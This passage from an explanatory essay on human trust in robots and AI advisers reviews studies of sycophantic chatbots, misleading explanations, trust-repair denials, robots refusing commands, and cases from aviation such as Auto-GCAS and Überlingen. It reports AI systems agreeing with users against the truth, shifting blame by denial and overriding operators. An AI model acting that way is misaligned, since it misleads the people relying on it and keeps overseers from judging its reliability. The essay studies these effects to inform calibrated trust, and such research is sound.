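The explosion lowered participants' ratings of the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity, and ability fell the most. When the guide blamed its sensor, benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels and ability partly recovered. When the guide described a deliberate choice, ability partly recovered, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. Participants also liked the guide less after this second explanation, although they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

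Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and robot guides, but with only 22 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. Both guides were also characters on a screen, and participants rated the human only 2.7 out of 5 for humanlikeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

The evidence that the two explanations had different effects is stronger than the evidence that explanations restored trust, because every participant heard one. Ability ratings might have risen anyway as the mission continued without another explosion. The wording of the explanations also differed in more than one way. The guide that blamed its sensor admitted that it had failed, which may have worked as an apology, while the other guide defended its decision.

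Participants saw the guide as more able after it admitted to a weak sensor, which surprised the researchers. Some participants seem to have judged the guide separately from its sensor, and so considered it competent even though the sensor was poor. This distinction offers an operator little reassurance, since a robot with excellent judgement and a weak sensor will still miss explosives.

A deliberate choice by the robot calls for a different kind of caution. The sensor may work well, but "take this route" no longer means that the robot has found no explosives there. As with the self-protecting robot, the operator needs to know what this robot detected.

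Ratings of the guide's integrity didn't recover after the choice, perhaps because participants learned only halfway through the mission that the guide didn't put their safety first. Kox and colleagues suggest that withholding this could have seemed dishonest, and that telling people beforehand might reduce the damage. Soldiers might also be more accepting than students of a guide that put the mission first. Participants had to follow the guide throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the lower ratings would have changed their behavior.

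### Why agreement can be worthless

A robot that never contradicted its operator would avoid these conflicts but would be useless as a check on what the operator sees. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users at the expense of the truth. Chatbots acquire it partly because developers train them on human ratings of their answers.

Suppose the operator announces that a room looks safe before the robot reports, and in half of all rooms the robot simply repeats the operator's view. In dangerous rooms, it then agrees 55 per cent of the time: 50 per cent from copying, and another 5 per cent because its sensor misses the threat. In safe rooms, it agrees 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore 55/95, or 0.58, compared with 0.11 for a robot that never copies. At a base rate of 50 per cent, the chance of a threat becomes:

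| How often the robot repeats the operator's view | Robot agrees that the room is safe | Robot reports a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 69% |
| In half of rooms | 13% | 69% |
| In 90% of rooms | 19% | 69% |
| Always | 20% | Never happens |

The more often the robot copies the operator, the less its agreement is worth. When the operator sees no threat, a warning from the robot is as reliable as ever, because the robot can't have copied it. But copying makes these warnings less frequent. In 100 dangerous rooms that look safe, a robot that never copies warns the operator 90 times, and one that copies at random half the time warns them 45 times. If it instead copied only when its readings were faint, its remaining warnings would deserve even more weight.

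*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that selective examples can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and considers two rules equally likely. The narrow rule, even numbers that go up by two, allows 10 sequences. The broad rule, any even numbers, allows 100, including those 10. The person tells a chatbot they suspect the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers a sequence that fits it, such as 8, 10, 12.

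The chatbot chose this sequence and a second example to fit the guess, so it would have offered them whichever rule was true. Someone who assumes that it drew them at random from the sequences the true rule allows will treat each as ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broader one. Their belief in the narrow rule will rise from 50 to 91 per cent after the first example and to 99 per cent after the second.

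If half of all users name the narrow rule and half name the broad one, the first group ends up 91 per cent sure of the narrow rule after one example. The second group ends up 9 per cent sure of it on average, because most of their examples rule it out. Average confidence in the narrow rule across all users is still 50 per cent, so individuals become more certain without the group getting closer to the truth.

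Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers over three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
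| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that confirmed the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed its ordinary behaviour | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as the chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if every dropout had failed to find the rule, the gap between that group and the ordinary chatbot group would still be large.

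Deliberate contradiction was about half as effective as random examples, and not significantly better than confirmation. A robot that always disagreed with its operator would be no more useful than one that always agreed, because its report would depend on the operator's opinion either way. Testers could check for this dependence by giving a robot the same sensor recordings twice, after telling it first that the operator sees a threat and then that the operator doesn't. An honest robot should report the same readings both times.

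### How people rate a machine that agrees with them

Sycophancy can make a machine seem more honest. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants, and finds that flattering answers raise moral trust in an AI. In one experiment, participants read an AI's response to a conflict in which most people thought the user was in the wrong. Those who read a flattering response rated the user's behaviour about 2 points more right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a response that agreed with the majority. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own, and the difference was about 1 point. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality.

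*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, found that participants trusted an objective version of an AI less than the ordinary version (3.73 out of 5, against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it. The two versions that the researchers had made more sycophantic also had lower average trust than the ordinary one. Participants rated the objective version lowest for respect, so they may have disliked its manner more than its honesty. If so, a robot that contradicts its operator politely might lose less trust.

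In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what people did as well as what they thought. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI, some with another person and some with nobody.

People rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, although they also considered them more sycophantic. An analysis of the conversations found that 87 per cent of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. With both kinds of adviser, people who felt that the adviser agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who received AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30)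 and no advice (£30.40).

The AI was also inconsistent. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the AI accommodating the user's perspective. A user who had only one conversation with it could not notice the inconsistency.

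These studies concern opinions, personal advice and, in the number task, reasoning. None had a machine contradict what a person could see. The calculation of what agreement is worth also applies to sensor reports, since it depends only on where the report comes from. People's liking for agreement may not carry over as well, because someone in a quarrel can't look up who was right, whereas an operator who sends a team into a room may soon find out that the robot's reassuring report was false. Operators who rarely learn what was in the room are probably more at risk of trusting a robot because it agrees with them.

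### The same conclusion for different reasons

A machine can also agree with someone's conclusion while giving reasons they reject. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement on conclusions from agreement on reasons, using 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas. They used a questionnaire about each person's values to work out which option those values favoured. For example, a participant who valued caring for others might face a choice between a promotion and more time with their children. Three chatbots then gave advice, and participants chose which one they would ask about a similar decision.

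| What the adviser shared with the participant's values | Example of its advice | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and reasons | Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for them | 31% |
| Conclusion only | Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Reasons only | Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for them | 40% |

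People most often chose the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the option they didn't seem to favour. They may want an adviser to show them an alternative they could accept. But Park and colleagues inferred which option participants favoured from the questionnaire rather than from what participants would have decided, and values don't fully determine decisions. Some participants who seemed to welcome disagreement may have already wanted the option the adviser recommended.

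The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without first seeing the advice. The adviser that shared both gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only the participants' reasons. The share of people who wanted none of the three advisers rose from 12 per cent for consulting an adviser to 38 per cent for letting one act on their behalf. Participants may have liked hearing a dissenting view when they could reject it, but been less willing to let the dissenter decide.

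In a perceptual conflict, the robot's reasons are useful because they show what evidence its conclusion rests on, provided they actually produced that conclusion. Suppose the operator and the robot both consider a room safe. The robot's agreement gives the operator new evidence if its reason is that its gas sensor found nothing, but not if its reason is that the operator reported a clear view. Reasons can also narrow a disagreement. The operator and the robot may both detect something warm behind the cabinet, which the robot classifies as a person and the operator takes for a radiator. Somebody can then settle the disagreement by looking behind the cabinet.

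## Can an explanation preserve warranted trust?

An explanation can help an operator catch a machine's mistake by showing them what to check, but it can also reassure them when the machine is wrong. Many experiments on explanation measure only trust, which isn't enough to distinguish these two effects.

### What the operator needs to know

When the robot contradicts what the operator sees, four pieces of information would help.

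| What the operator needs to know | Example from the search robot | Belief it informs |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot sensed | A heat source behind the cabinet and no gas | Ability, and integrity if someone can compare the report with the recording |
| How reliable that sensor is here | It often mistakes radiators for people in heated rooms | Ability |
| What the robot inferred | An 80 per cent chance that the heat comes from a person | Ability, and integrity if the robot draws the same inference everywhere |
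| What it is trying to achieve | It warns the team of any risk above 10 per cent, even if this delays the search | Benevolence, and integrity if it applies the rule it states |

Wang, Pynadath and Hill showed in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* that a simulated reconnaissance robot can produce such messages automatically. The robot chose its actions using a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting when the true state of the world is hidden. The model already contains the robot's observations, the error rates of its sensors, its beliefs about each building, and the value it places on its teammate's health and on saving time. The researchers wrote sentence templates that put each of these into words.

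An explanation can easily leave out how reliable the sensor is. One of their sample messages includes a warning that the robot's image processing misses armed gunmen 30 per cent of the time. Suppose 50 of 100 buildings contain gunmen and the camera never reports one who isn't there. The camera finds nobody in the 50 safe buildings and in 15 of the dangerous ones, so 15 of its 65 clear reports (23 per cent) are wrong. A robot that said only "my camera has detected no gunmen" would describe its observation truthfully, but the operator couldn't tell how much danger remained.

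### Leaving the planned route

Robots can also contradict what an operator expects them to do. In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 people videos of a search and rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later departed from it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four versions of the second debriefing.

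In *Explanations and trust*, people's trust in the robot and belief in its ability, benevolence and integrity all fell after it behaved unexpectedly. The decline was smallest when the robot described what it had noticed in its surroundings to explain why it had left the path. But participants were watching someone else's robot, so we can't infer from their ratings whether they would have followed it.

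In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies from a helicopter. In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. In the next mission, it turned off the route before the river was in view. It gave half the participants spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, but said nothing to the others.

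Perceived trustworthiness stayed stable when the robot explained the detour and fell when it didn't. Just after the turn, ratings were 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale with the explanation than without it. Participants then learned either that they had arrived two minutes early or that the riverbed contained quicksand and the mission had failed. Those whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed, and the explanation didn't reduce the effect of failure.

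The robot gave the same explanation in both cases, but it was misleading in the second because the riverbed had not fully dried out. Just before the outcome, the two groups that heard the explanation did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the robot. The explanation preserved trust whether or not the route was good, and participants could not check the explanation when they heard it.

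Beliefs about ability and integrity followed this pattern, but the detour had little effect on perceived benevolence. The groups with good and bad outcomes already differed in perceived benevolence before the detour, so we can't attribute their later difference wholly to the outcome. The silent robot's lack of a voice may also have affected the results, though Kox and colleagues point out that routine spoken updates made no difference in training. Participants had to stay with the robot throughout, so the experiment couldn't test whether the explanation would have led them to follow the robot into the quicksand.

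### Declining a command

A robot that refuses to help gives the operator a reason to doubt its commitment to the team as well as its competence. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied this with a computer game in which 38 people searched a burning building and put out fires, some of which required the robot's help. Halfway through, the robot declined to come and was unavailable for 30 seconds. It was helping someone evacuate, but the players couldn't see this. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first.

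| Trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop, but trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues suggest that players' immediate emotional reaction to rejection may be separate from their later judgement. The robot's later cooperation may also have supported its explanation. A player who knew about the evacuation could see the robot's return as a sign that it had finished an urgent job, whereas one who had heard only "I'm busy" still didn't know why it had left.

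A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gave less clear evidence. Scores out of 100 fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Only the first decline was statistically significant, but the two were too similar to show much benefit from explaining. "I'm busy" is curt, so some of the difference during the game could come from rudeness. Players also needed the robot for some fires, so they couldn't show distrust by working without it.

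People can strongly approve of a refusal when they know it is justified. Another paper with the same main title, *When Robots Say No* (2025), presents a benchmark for robots that disobey on ethical grounds. In its human study, participants read short scenarios in which someone gave a robot an unsafe command. They rated their trust at 2.84 out of 7 for a robot that complied, 6.11 for one that refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 for one that proposed a safer alternative.

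Those readers knew that the command was unsafe, but an operator who orders the robot into a room that looks empty doesn't know this, because they and the robot disagree about whether the room is safe. If the operator is right, the refusal only delays the search, however considerately the robot words it.

### Higher trust and better decisions

Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires a robot that is sometimes wrong and participants who are free to ignore it. The reconnaissance experiment by Wang and colleagues had both. Each of the 140 people in the analysis completed three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot. As in the experiments by Gurney and colleagues, the robot scanned each building first, and participants then chose whether to put on protective gear. The gear took time to put on, but entering a dangerous building without it sent the team back to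 the start.

Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it called some dangerous buildings safe. The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence percentage, or with what each sensor had detected.

The researchers report how often people followed the robot and how often they made the correct decision. From these we can estimate how well people told its good advice from its bad. With the faulty robot, about one report in six was wrong. People are correct when they follow a right report or reject a wrong one, so if f and g are the shares of right and wrong reports they follow:

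compliance = (5/6) × f + (1/6) × g

correct decisions = (5/6) × f + (1/6) × (1 − g)

Without an explanation, compliance was 74.2 per cent, and 71.9 per cent of decisions were correct. Solving the equations gives f = 78 per cent and g = 57 per cent. These estimates are approximate because teams that restarted a mission met some buildings more than once.

| Faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With observations |
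|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Right reports followed (estimated) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong reports followed (estimated) | 57% | 28% | 34% |

Both kinds of explanation helped people accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. When the faulty camera led the robot to a wrong verdict, its other sensors often contradicted the camera, which lowered the confidence percentage and made it a useful warning. People who saw the sensor observations could notice the contradiction themselves. For example, if the camera had found no gunmen but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation, it made sense to put on protective gear.

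Trust ratings alone would have been misleading. With an explanation, people trusted the faulty robot's ability about as much as other participants trusted the flawless robot's, for which average ratings were between 6.18 and 6.57. This seems too generous as a judgement of the faulty robot's skill, since its camera was no better than before. But the robot had become more useful because people could tell from its messages when to ignore it, and Wang and colleagues think the ratings may reflect this. Explanations made no significant difference with the flawless robot.

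*Is It My Looks?*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, reports a later experiment in a similar simulation and finds that people can make better decisions while understanding the machine less well. Each of 61 students at a US military school worked with eight versions of a robot that was right in 12 of every 15 buildings.

| | Verdict only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, from 1 to 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
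| Followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Felt they understood its decisions, from 1 to 7 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly identified the faulty part | 41.4% | 27.5% |

Here the students trusted the robot more when it stated its confidence as a percentage, but followed it less often. By the same method as before, they followed nearly every wrong report without the percentage and about a third with it. With the percentage, they also felt they understood the robot better, though fewer could say which part was broken. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because students without the percentage had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

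An operator who relies on the robot's confidence percentage could be misled when it stops tracking errors. If soot covered the lens of a robot whose only working sensor was its camera, the robot might miss everyone in the room and still report high confidence, because no other sensor could reveal the error. An operator who knew that the camera was the weak part would have some protection against being misled.

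### When an AI's components agree

A robot could also show the operator a separate verdict from each of its components. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with used cars. They asked 240 people to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system built on the language model GPT-5.1. Some saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on specifications such as mileage. Half of each group received written explanations too.

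The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the two component verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

| | Overall verdict only | Component verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Components agree: people follow correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Components agree: people reject wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
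| Components conflict: people follow correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Components conflict: people reject wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the system's components agree made people more willing to follow both good and bad advice, while seeing them conflict had no effect. Accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points when the components agreed, because there was three times as much good advice as bad. If people had reacted the same way to a system that was right half the time, their accuracy would have fallen by 1.7 points. It would have stayed the same with a system that was right about 58 per cent of the time.

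Written explanations had a somewhat better effect, raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, with no clear change in how often people rejected wrong advice. Yet even the group that received both explanations and component verdicts made the correct decision only 66.9 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent they would have reached by always following the system's advice.

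Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. But nobody had told participants that agreement between the verdicts meant nothing here, so it was understandable that they found it reassuring.

The experiment can't show whether people would ignore a conflict that predicted errors. Conflicts didn't predict errors here, so participants lost nothing by ignoring them, and they received no feedback that could teach them what a conflict meant. Mishra and colleagues also didn't record whether participants looked at the component verdicts on each trial, so some may have missed the conflicts. The experiment can't establish why agreement was persuasive either. The researchers suggest testing a display that shows component verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the system's reliability.

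### Apologies, promises and denials

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes how four responses to a robot's mistake are supposed to restore trust. An apology invites forgiveness, and a promise to do better encourages people to forget the past. A denial shifts the blame, largely by giving people inaccurate information. An explanation tells people what happened.

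Esterwood tested all of these in a simulated warehouse, where a robot picked out boxes and a participant checked their serial numbers against a display. After the robot brought three wrong boxes, none of the strategies fully restored beliefs about the robot's ability or integrity, and denials were the least effective. Participants could see the serial numbers, so they had good evidence of the errors whatever the robot said.

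In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), which models a person's trust as either high or low, a robot was more likely to keep high trust after a failed delivery if it denied responsibility than if it gave an explanation. High trust survived with a probability of 0.88 after a denial, 0.83 after a short explanation and 0.67 after a long one. Low trust never recovered after a denial and was most likely to recover after a long explanation.

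A designer who only wanted to keep trust high would therefore choose denial for people who already trusted the robot. But a failed delivery is a reason to trust the robot less, so the long explanation may have produced the more accurate opinion. Explanations can also shift blame. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that had deviated from a person's instructions regained the most trust when it blamed external factors and the least when it blamed a lack of integrity.

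An honest apology can still be uninformative. In half the missions in the military school experiment, the robot afterwards acknowledged each mistake and promised to update its algorithms. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. The students had already discovered each mistake on entering the building, and they never worked with the same robot again, so they couldn't see whether it kept its promise.

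*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that a robot's expressions after a failure made people feel better about the interaction but only partly repaired their beliefs about the robot's reliability. More pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its error. The paper recommends that after repeated errors, perhaps as few as two, a robot should ask people to confirm its decisions. Unlike an apology, a request for confirmation gives the operator a chance to catch the next mistake.

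### How an operator could find the mistake

An explanation is evidence that a report is right only if a mistaken robot would be less likely to give one that holds up. For our original robot and operator, at a base rate of 50 per cent, the chance of a threat is 69 per cent when the robot reports one and the operator sees nothing. If the robot can produce a plausible explanation whether it is right or wrong, hearing one does not change that figure.

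Now suppose the robot points to something the operator can check, such as a warm shape that moves. Assume the check succeeds in 90 per cent of cases where the threat is real and 30 per cent where it isn't. A successful check raises the chance of a threat to 87 per cent, and a failed one lowers it to 24 per cent. If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad, the team should stay out if the check succeeds and enter if it fails.

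| What the robot offers | It can reveal a mistake if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | It names something the operator can check | A mistaken robot would give an equally convincing one |
| Apology | It tells the operator about an error they hadn't noticed | The robot doesn't know that it was wrong |
| Stated confidence | The percentage falls when errors are more likely | The fault leaves the percentage high |
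| Raw evidence | The operator can recognise what the robot misread | The operator can't interpret it, or the sensor recorded something false |

Raw evidence is most useful when the sensor works but the robot draws the wrong conclusion. For example, a heat image might show that what the robot took for a person has the straight edges and pipework of a radiator. If the robot reports an odourless gas, a graph of the sensor's readings would mean little to an operator who didn't know what normal readings looked like, and it wouldn't reveal whether the sensor was contaminated. A second detector would be a better check.

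In the reconnaissance experiments, the robot described its findings in words and didn't show participants its recordings. In the used-car study, everyone could examine the photographs and specifications that the AI had judged, so there was no comparison group to show how much this access helped. The case for showing people raw evidence therefore rests partly on other work. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that transparency helps most when people can use it to verify an answer. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors. An operator studying a diagram of the robot's reasoning might similarly pay less attention to the room.

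An operator at a doorway may not have time for inspection. The robot's short spoken updates in the river mission had no measurable effect on participants' workload, but interpreting a heat image would probably demand more attention. The robot could first say in one sentence what it detected, where, and how often that sensor is wrong in such rooms, then show the image if the operator asks.

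## What has happened in aircraft, railways and hospitals?

Pilots, railway signallers and doctors have years of training, and their mistakes can kill people. Neither is true of the students and online volunteers in most laboratory studies of trust in machines. Records of professionals' work are therefore a more demanding test of the laboratory findings, but causes are harder to identify because several things usually change at once.

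### When a pilot's body is wrong

The closest real counterpart to our operator's problem at the doorway is spatial disorientation, in which a healthy pilot's sense of motion contradicts correctly working instruments. It usually happens in cloud or darkness, when the pilot can't see the horizon.

Fluid-filled canals in the inner ear detect rotation. When an aircraft begins to turn, the fluid lags behind the walls of the canals and bends sensory hairs, so the pilot feels the turn. If the turn continues at a steady rate for about 20 seconds, the fluid catches up and the pilot feels as if they are flying straight. When they level the wings, the fluid keeps moving for a while, which feels like a turn in the opposite direction and tempts them to roll back into the first one.

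The pilot's sense of weight doesn't correct this error. In a smooth, level turn, gravity and the force of the turn together press the pilot straight down into the seat, however steeply the aircraft banks. The pilot's apparent weight is their normal weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so at 30 degrees they feel only 15 per cent heavier.

Speeding up causes a different illusion. The organs that sense tilt can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, so an acceleration of 0.3 g can feel like tipping backwards by about 17 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 0.3). A pilot taking off over dark water may feel the nose rising too steeply and push it down towards the sea.

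In a long turn without a visible horizon, a pilot would feel level whether or not the wings were. The feeling therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and deserves almost no weight as evidence that the wings are level.

Instructors teach pilots to fly by the instruments and ignore conflicting bodily sensations, but also to compare the attitude indicator, which displays an artificial horizon, with instruments that work in other ways, such as the altimeter and the compass. If the artificial horizon is level while the heading keeps changing and the altitude keeps falling, the attitude indicator has probably failed. If the instruments are all consistent and conflict only with what the pilot feels, the pilot should follow the instruments. Pilots often can't stop feeling a false turn, but they can follow the instruments anyway.

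Some instructors also spin trainees in a rotating chair with their eyes shut and ask which way they are turning. The trainees get it wrong and find out within seconds. This lowers their confidence in their own senses without teaching them anything new about instruments. If people weigh trust against self-confidence, as Lee and Moray proposed, that should be enough to change whether they follow their senses or the instruments.

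Despite training, pilots still fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to it. Causes include disorientation and fainting under the forces of a tight turn.

### A system that takes the controls

The US Air Force and its partners spent three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, to prevent these crashes. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

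Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why that wasn't enough. Warning systems are prone to false alarms, which erode trust. An unconscious pilot can't respond even to a correct warning, and a disoriented pilot may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so they make their main decision about relying on it before there is any danger, when they choose whether to leave it on. This explains why its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. A hypothetical version might prevent 98 per cent of crashes and annoy nobody. A more cautious version could prevent 99.5 per cent while it is on, but interrupt pilots so often that they switch it off for a tenth of their flying. If pilots are equally likely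 to get into danger with the system on or off, the cautious version would prevent only about 90 per cent of crashes overall.

To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the system has to act. It begins when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

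The budget is a length of time, whereas earlier designs used height above the ground. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres in a second and a half, while one sinking at 20 metres per second loses 30, so any fixed height would trigger too early for the second aircraft or too late for the first.

An activation can still seem needless, because the pilot never finds out what would have happened without it. A pilot who was about to pull up will feel interrupted, perhaps rightly, but a disoriented pilot who believed the wings were level could mistakenly feel the same. The activations that save disoriented pilots are therefore among those that most contradict what the pilot perceives.

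### Three years with F-16 pilots

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, a pull-up that resembled their own training, and two arrows on the head-up display that move toward each other as an activation approaches. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) recalls a pilot who expected that pilots would turn the automation off if it made a single mistake.

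The Air Force then studied operational pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
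| Understanding | Little knowledge, much confusion | Growing | Part of pilot training |
| Nuisance activations | Early errors caused uncertainty | Growing concern | A fix was on the way |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced one.

Some units flew with the system off in the first year, but the early errors didn't destroy trust permanently, as the pilot quoted by Hobbs and colleagues had feared they would. According to Lyons, trust depended on how pilots explained the errors and whether they received technical information about them. This fits the laboratory finding that the same failure can lead people to different beliefs.

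Trust also rose during the year when concern about nuisance activations was growing. By then, pilots had heard about people whose lives the system had saved, which gave them a reason to put up with some interruptions. Lyons describes a video of a student's rescue as the tipping point. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) probably reports on the same rescue. If so, the most persuasive rescue involved no conflict between the system and what the pilot perceived, because the pilot was unconscious. The first save came closer to such a conflict. Air Force Magazine describes the system pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack at the last possible second.

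Rescue stories are good evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it, but they don't show how often it activates needlessly. The rescue counts also come mainly from organisations that developed the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lists 12 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13, presumably as of a different date.

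We can't tell how much of the rise in trust came from the rescues. Over the same three years, pilots learned more about the system, and engineers improved it using the researchers' findings. Pilots also practised with a control that let them trigger a recovery themselves, so the manoeuvre became familiar. The number of people surveyed fell by almost half, and it's unclear from the summary whether the same people answered each time.

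High trust isn't necessarily calibrated trust, either. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them, and might use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, the arrows had become part of strafing training and operations. Pilots may have been using them as a cue to pull out in time, or the arrows may have encouraged lower attacks, and a trust rating can't show which.

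### Who contradicted whom at Überlingen?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

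| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, after both have descended from 36,000 |

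The main conflict was therefore between an automated instruction and a human one. The Tupolev crew noticed the conflict and followed the controller. In the cockpit recording, one person points out that TCAS "says climb", and another replies that the controller "is guiding us down".

What the crew could see mattered less. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* notes that the night was clear and the crews saw each other, but it is hard to judge another aircraft's height and distance from its lights in a dark sky. Someone in the Tupolev remarked that the other aircraft was going below them, though it isn't clear whether they were looking out of the window or at a display. If anything, that was a reason to climb. So Überlingen is only partly a case of a machine contradicting perception, and what the crew saw may have supported the machine's instruction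 to climb.

The controller also didn't know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do, though he could see both aircraft on radar. The TCAS units in the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft move apart if both crews comply, but they move the same way if one crew does the opposite. The controller's order to descend would have been reasonable if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing was descending as TCAS had instructed.

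The crew had 36 seconds between the order to climb and the collision, hardly enough time to work this out, so they needed a clear rule. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international regulations on responding to TCAS instructions ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators blamed both the Tupolev crew and the controller, who was working alone, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. International procedures now tell pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

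Nobody could ask the crew afterwards why they acted as they did. They may have trusted the controller more than the machine, believed that the rules required them to obey him, or simply continued a descent they had already begun.

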